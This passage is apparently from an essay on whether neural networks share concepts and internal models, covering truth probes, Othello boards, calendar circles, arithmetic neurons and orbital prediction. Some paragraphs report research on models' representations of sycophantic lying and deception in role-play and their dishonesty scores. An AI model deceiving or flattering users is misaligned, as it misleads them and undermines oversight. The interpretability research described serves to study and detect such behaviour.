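A simple model explains how this can happen. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues described two directions in language models, one that tracks τ and one that tracks τ × p. The second represents whether the statement would be true with any "not" removed. It is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", because Paris is in France.

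A probe that gives these directions weights a and b produces the score

aτ + bτp = (a + bp)τ.

For plain statements, the probe's score is (a + b)τ, so any probe classifies them correctly if a + b is positive, and training on plain statements alone can't distinguish the two directions. For negated statements, the score is (a − b)τ, which has the wrong sign whenever b is larger than a. The network may still have had a general truth direction, which a probe trained on both kinds of statement could have found.

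Truth probes for different domains can be nearly at right angles and still share a direction. Suppose each of two probes gives a weight of 1 to a shared direction and 3 to a clue that is useful only in its own domain. The cosine of the angle between them is then (1 × 1)/(√10 × √10), or 0.1. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for several sets of factual questions worked on one another's questions, but that the directions for different domains were at right angles. It concludes that there is no universal representation of truth, though the probes could still share a direction, as in this example.

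Training one probe on every dataset doesn't settle the matter either. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, some probes transferred badly. One trained on a kind of lying that reverses expectations scored only about 0.28 on the five types of truth. But a probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, which the paper takes as evidence of general truth directions. Such a probe could, however, be the sum of a separate direction for each dataset, as long as each direction has little effect on the other datasets. A better test is to train on all but one dataset and see whether the probe works on the one left out.

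Training may also change the answer. The same paper found that a network's representation of sycophantic lying, in which it tells users what they want to hear, was closer to its representations of other kinds of untruth before it was trained as a chat assistant than afterwards. Researchers who find that two representations coincide in one version of a network therefore can't assume that they coincide in the next.

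On balance, the results fit a mixture of general and more specific directions better than either extreme. But a probe for truth may not be detecting a concept of truth. A child who believes that dogs bark, and doesn't believe that cats do, treats the two claims differently without having to think that either is true. Similarly, a network could separate statements it has learned to accept from the rest without representing the concept TRUE.

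### What a researcher should check

Suppose a company finds a direction for deception in a language model during role-play, and removes it. If the model uses the same direction whenever it deceives anyone, removing it may also make the model's financial advice more honest. If the model uses that direction only in role-play, the company has learned nothing about the financial advice and would be wrong to call the model safe on this evidence.

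An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that real cases may lie between a single shared representation and fully separate ones. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty and other principles, and it became more honest on two tests that didn't ask for reflections. They then removed directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly". On a test about made-up software bugs, training had lowered the dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, and removing the directions raised it to 0.22. On a test about deceptive roles, training had lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions raised it only to 0.23. The comparison is rough because the researchers removed different sets of words in the two tests, but the second result would have been hard to predict from the first.

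To check whether a network shares one representation of BATTERY across wiring a lamp, planning a budget and sorting the rubbish, a researcher could find a direction for batteries using only texts about circuits, then test it on texts about prices and waste. The test texts should also differ from the circuit texts in format and wording, and some should contain negations, because otherwise the direction may only track a template. She should repeat the test at several layers before concluding that the direction doesn't transfer. If she uses a sparse autoencoder, she should also try dictionaries of several sizes and distrust any split of the concept into separate features that appears at only one size.

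Next, she would swap the battery direction for one that represents newspapers. If the network uses one representation throughout, its disposal advice should change from a battery collection point to the paper bin, and its price estimate should change too. A random change of equal size should have neither effect, and the swap should leave answers about spoons the same. She should also test some routine writing, since a swap that changes every answer about Spanish can leave the network still writing in Spanish.

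Even if changing a network's representation of batteries in circuits also changes its advice on disposing of them, the network might have two linked representations, one for circuits and one for waste, with the first activating the second. In people, a perfect link is very hard to distinguish from a shared concept. In a network, a researcher can hold the suspected second representation fixed while changing the first. If the advice on disposal still changes, the change doesn't depend on that link. If the advice stops changing, the first representation was affecting the advice through the second.

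Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test using questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying a spider before counting its legs. They swapped the part of the intermediate concept's representation that lay outside the word directions, which changed the answer in 28% of trials. When they held the relevant word directions fixed, the figure fell to 6%, so most of the effect had passed through those directions.

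## Whether representations in neural networks belong to internal models

A network could use the same direction for batteries in every task and still have no internal model of batteries, meaning no internal structure that represents how batteries work or what people do with them. The direction might only make certain words more likely. Before we call it part of an internal model, we need to know how it relates to other features and how the network uses those relations.

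### Three conditions

Suppose a network answers questions about a railway line that runs from Ash through Birch and Cedar to Dell. It might have a feature for each station and a list of memorised answers, such as two stops from Ash to Cedar. An internal model of the line would meet three further conditions:

- Its parts stand in relations that mirror the subject. For example, the features for the four stations lie in the right order along a line in activation space.
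- The network computes with those relations. It works out the number of stops between two stations from how far apart their features are.
- Changing one part changes the predictions accordingly. If a researcher moves the feature for Cedar beyond the one for Dell, the network should put Cedar three stops from Ash and Dell two, and leave Birch where it was.

Features can meet the first condition without meeting the second. The stations might lie in order only because people tend to mention neighbouring stations together, while the network gets its answers from the memorised list.

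Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from a less demanding definition. A network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read some aspect of the world from its activations. They add that the network has learned this model only if no equally simple function could read the same thing from the input. This second condition is useful because statistics about which words occur together already contain rough information about geography and social life. But the definition doesn't require several related parts, so a single neuron can count as a world model.

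### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player has to know who owns every disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, in order, and never the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before training. Li and colleagues then trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was still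 illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorising games can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues next tried to read the board from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, but nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks themselves, got as few as 1.7% wrong. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself rather than find it in the activations. However, the same kind of probe got about 26% of squares wrong on an untrained network, so much of its accuracy on the trained network must come from what that network learned.

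Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work well after all if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Some simple algebra shows why this matters. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A disc belongs to the player whose turn it is if

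m = c × t

is +1. To recover the colour from m, a probe would have to multiply m by t, which a linear probe can't do. The network has an obvious use for m, because the rule for trapping discs is the same for both players once we state it in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's.

The third condition holds too. When researchers change the activations so that one disc appears to belong to the other player, the network predicts moves that are legal on the altered board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the directions for the squares are arranged roughly like the board. It argues that the network relates the squares to one another rather than storing 64 separate facts.

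In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that these networks rely on an internal board. They assigned random labels to Othello boards, trained networks on a few labelled games and checked which labels the networks gave to other games. A network that relied on an internal board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On this test, where a perfect score is 1, a network of the type that Li and colleagues used scored 0.70, and a network with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71. The networks with earlier Othello training were also especially likely to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves.

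The two findings are compatible, since a network can have an internal board and not use it when learning something new. If that happens here, C3 IS MINE belongs to one internal model and is confined to it. That would be a weak kind of confinement, though, because a network that has only predicted Othello moves has had nowhere else to use the feature.

### Two games on one board

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a single network on 20 million games of ordinary Othello and 20 million games of a variant. When a move in the variant traps a long line of discs, only the two at the ends of the line change colour, so the same moves can produce different boards in the two games. Because no single board could be right for both, we have a reason to count two models that doesn't depend on which features they contain.

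Chawla and colleagues used ordinary games to find the direction for a concept such as C3 IS MINE, then used that direction to alter the board during games of the variant. This changed the predicted moves nearly as well as a direction found in the variant. The directions for the two games differed most for the squares where the games were most likely to differ. A small group of components in the fourth and fifth of the network's eight layers determined which game's rules it applied. After some openings that are legal in both games, 48% of the network's support for moves allowed in only one game went to those allowed in ordinary Othello. By changing those components, Chawla and colleagues could raise this share to 68% or reduce it to 1%.

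This is the clearest case so far of one feature in several internal models. The network does have a switch for the rules, so a residentialist could say that it has one model of both games. But the two sets of rules are incompatible, and if a switch is enough to merge incompatible models, it is hard to see how any two models in one network could count as separate.

Another of their networks learned ordinary Othello alongside a copy with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The directions for corresponding squares in the two games were no more alike than random directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03. Rotating the whole set of directions once in each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, whereas fitting a rotation to random directions gives only 0.68. So the network seems to have two copies of one structure. If a feature's role determines which concept it is,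 C3 IS MINE is the same concept in both copies. A researcher who compared only the directions would miss this and conclude that the two games had nothing in common.

### Days of the week in a circle

A language model deals with many subjects, so its internal models are harder to find. The days of the week are a promising place to look because their order is simple and undisputed. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched two small language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for features that need more than one direction. They excluded any feature that splits into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together. Among the remaining features, the seven days and the twelve months each lay in calendar order around a circle.

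A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic. If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day k lies at an angle of 2πk/7, and going forward d days means turning by 2πd/7. Friday is day 4, so four days after Friday is 8/7 of a turn from Monday. That is one full turn plus one day, which is Tuesday.

The circle of days could make a point on it a day of the week, but something outside the circle, such as the word "Monday" or the start of the working week, has to make it Monday in particular. MONDAY looks like an ideal example for a residentialist because a point on a circle has no features of its own that could make it Monday, so it seems to be Monday only because it comes after Sunday and before Tuesday. But every other day also has a neighbour on each side, and turning the whole circle by one day keeps all the relations between its points the same, just as swapping molybdenum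 and niobium changed nothing in a thin model of metals.

It is also doubtful that the network uses the circle to count days. Engels and colleagues changed the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that they were the "fundamental unit of computation" for such problems. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) concluded instead that a closely related network, Llama-3.1-8B, uses ordinary addition. When asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

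To show this, they copied part of the network's activations from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. The network then output the sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases (counting those in which it output 114 instead) and never output a month. Two questions whose answer was September could produce 9 and 21, so at that stage the network had not yet reduced the sum to a number from 1 to 12. It computed the sum in layer 18, but the circle for the answer became readable only in layers 22 to 25.

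Both groups could be right that the circle affects the answer. Moving August to a different place on the circle may change which number goes into the sum, even if the network never turns the circle to find the answer. In that case, the circle meets the first condition but not the second, at least for questions of this kind. Feucht and colleagues didn't test questions such as how many months separate July from September. The conclusion would change if the network answered those by comparing positions on the circle.

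The circle may owe its shape to the text that the network learned from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. January and March, for example, appear together about as often as June and August. If we want to summarise a table of such frequencies with two numbers for each month, a natural choice for month k is

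(cos 2πk/12, sin 2πk/12),

which puts the months on a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove a result of this kind for simple networks that represent words by the company they keep, and find similar shapes in large language models. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the explanation to other symmetries, including those of musical chords. A circle of months is therefore weak evidence of a calendar model, since a network could acquire it without ever having to count months.

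Researchers also disagree about whether the points between two days mean anything. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that moving the activations along the curve changed the network's output smoothly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that this happened only in layers near the output. When they moved the activations in an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and then changed quickly on the way to the next. Moving halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the network's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction that tracked early and late shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

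A calendar model can work with seven separate states, so a network could have one even if the points between its representations of the days have no meaning. A point between Monday and Tuesday may therefore not represent "Monday night".

### Is addition a model or a bag of tricks?

If Llama-3.1-8B counts months by adding numbers, the question becomes whether its way of adding is itself an internal model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each of the important neurons responds to a narrow pattern in the problem and makes answers that fit the pattern more likely. For 26 + 38, we can imagine one neuron promoting answers in the sixties, another answers that end in 4, and a third even numbers. Together they would give 64 the most support, though none of them adds the numbers. Real neurons are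 less tidy; for example, the ten answers that one of them promotes most strongly include 5, 05, 005 and 905, but also 948 and 324.

On this description, a feature such as ENDS IN 4 has no internal model. It doesn't represent 64 as one more than 63, and it could still work if the neuron for the sixties were removed.

Feucht and colleagues found more order in Llama-3.1-8B. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of those in the part of the layer they studied. Turning these off reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while turning off all the others there reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group adds numbers on its own circle, with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers to a full turn. When the network adds 6 and 8, for example, 6 is six tenths of a turn on the circle of 10 and 8 is eight tenths. Together they make one full turn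 and four tenths, so the answer ends in 4. On the circle of 2, both numbers come back to the start, so the answer is even.

A neuron that responds to even answers is part of this system, though it may at first look like an isolated trick. When Feucht and colleagues turned off the two neurons for odd and even, the network became more likely to give answers that were off by one. The circles also meet the third condition, with a reservation. The researchers used directions they had found in ordinary addition to set the circles to a different sum during questions about months, weekdays and hours, and the answers mostly changed to match. But they had to make the features ten times stronger than usual, which suggests that later layers also get information about the sum from elsewhere.

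The features for numbers seem to belong to one internal model of addition, which the network uses for several subjects. But the network uses other knowledge that we might expect to belong to the same model only for calendar questions. It can usually count forward from August past December, yet it can't do the corresponding calculation, 14 modulo 12, when it is presented as arithmetic. The network can also add correctly but fail to convert the sum into the right month. This often happened on the month questions it got wrong. For example, when asked which month comes twenty months after October, it reached the right sum, 30, but converted it into the wrong month.

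The "bag of heuristics" description would fit better if the circles worked only for small numbers or familiar combinations. Feucht and colleagues say that they can't assume other networks add in this way. The network they studied is much smaller than the leading language models of 2026, whose greater size may have let them learn a tidier method or more heuristics.

### Orbits without forces

A network can make excellent predictions about a subject without having the internal model a scientist would expect. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity, and the ellipses were accurate enough to predict where a planet would be the next year. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network is more like Kepler or Newton. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving round suns and trained a network with 109 million parameters to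 predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to give the strength of the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The program should have found Newton's law of gravitation, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Instead it found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on the planet's distance from its sun. When they gave another network the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

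The experiment shows that the network had no representation of force that it could readily use, but doesn't settle whether it had an internal model of something else. We shouldn't conclude that the network contains five strange laws of gravity, because a program that searches for formulas will find one for any set of poor predictions.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the network might have been able to learn one under different conditions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead trained networks on continuous coordinates, added some noise to the past positions, and varied how many past positions a network could use.

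With 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, the result was the reverse, about 0.999 for the forces and 0.9 for the ellipse. A standard approximation helps to explain this. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t, and a is its acceleration, then after a short interval Δt,

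r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)².

Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so the network has to compute a, which depends on the pull of the sun. With 100 positions, it can fit the ellipse and follow the curve. The networks with more past positions also made more accurate predictions, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick a Keplerian network over a Newtonian one.

Liu and colleagues read these quantities from the activations but didn't change them, so they showed only that their networks meet the first condition. One could double the force encoded in the network that sees two positions and check whether the predicted path bends twice as much. If it did, the feature would probably belong to an internal model of motion under gravity. In the other network, one could lengthen the encoded ellipse and check whether the planet also takes longer to complete its orbit.

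### What a label such as FORCE leaves out

A researcher who had probed only for force in the network that fits ellipses would have found a direction with an R² of about 0.9, which is high enough that she might well have labelled it FORCE. The label would have suggested that the network predicts orbits from forces, as Newton did, when it probably predicts them from the shape of the curve.

The label can mislead even when the R² is 0.999. In the orbits that Liu and colleagues simulated, a planet's own mass doesn't affect its path, so the force on the planet and its acceleration are the same up to a constant. Their probe could equally well have found ACCELERATION. A person with the concept FORCE can tell the two apart. If she leans on a piano with its brakes on, she knows she is pushing it even though it isn't accelerating. She can also use the same concept to think about a stretched spring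 or a book on a shelf. A network wouldn't learn any of this from simulated orbits.

One might object that a network needn't represent anything about springs to represent force. On this view, a feature represents force if it reliably tracks force and the network uses it, whatever else the network represents. Conceptual atomists hold a similar view about people, and Putnam could think about elms while knowing almost nothing about them.

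In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found one neuron that indicated whether a review was favourable as accurately as the best systems of the time. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count this neuron as a world model, treating the writer's attitude as the part of the world it represents. But the neuron has no parts that could be related to one another, so by the three conditions it isn't an internal model, just as a bare label such as BALFOUR wasn't a mental model.

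The rival view is right that a feature can represent something without belonging to an internal model. If every representation had to belong to one, the neuron would represent nothing, and we would have no explanation for why it sorts reviews so well. But the neuron may still not be a concept, because concepts can be recombined. A reviewer may hate a blender and expect her sister to love it. Anyone with the concept LIKE can think both things at once, but a neuron that tracks the tone of a review has only one value at a time. The network would need other features to represent who likes what.

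How much this matters depends on how the feature is used. A shop that sorts its reviews needs only reliable detection, but someone who wants to predict how a network will behave in an unfamiliar situation also needs to know what the feature is connected to, which a one-word label leaves out. A label such as "Tracks acceleration towards the sun in simulated orbits, effect on predictions untested" is clumsy, but readers are less likely to infer from it that the network also understands springs.
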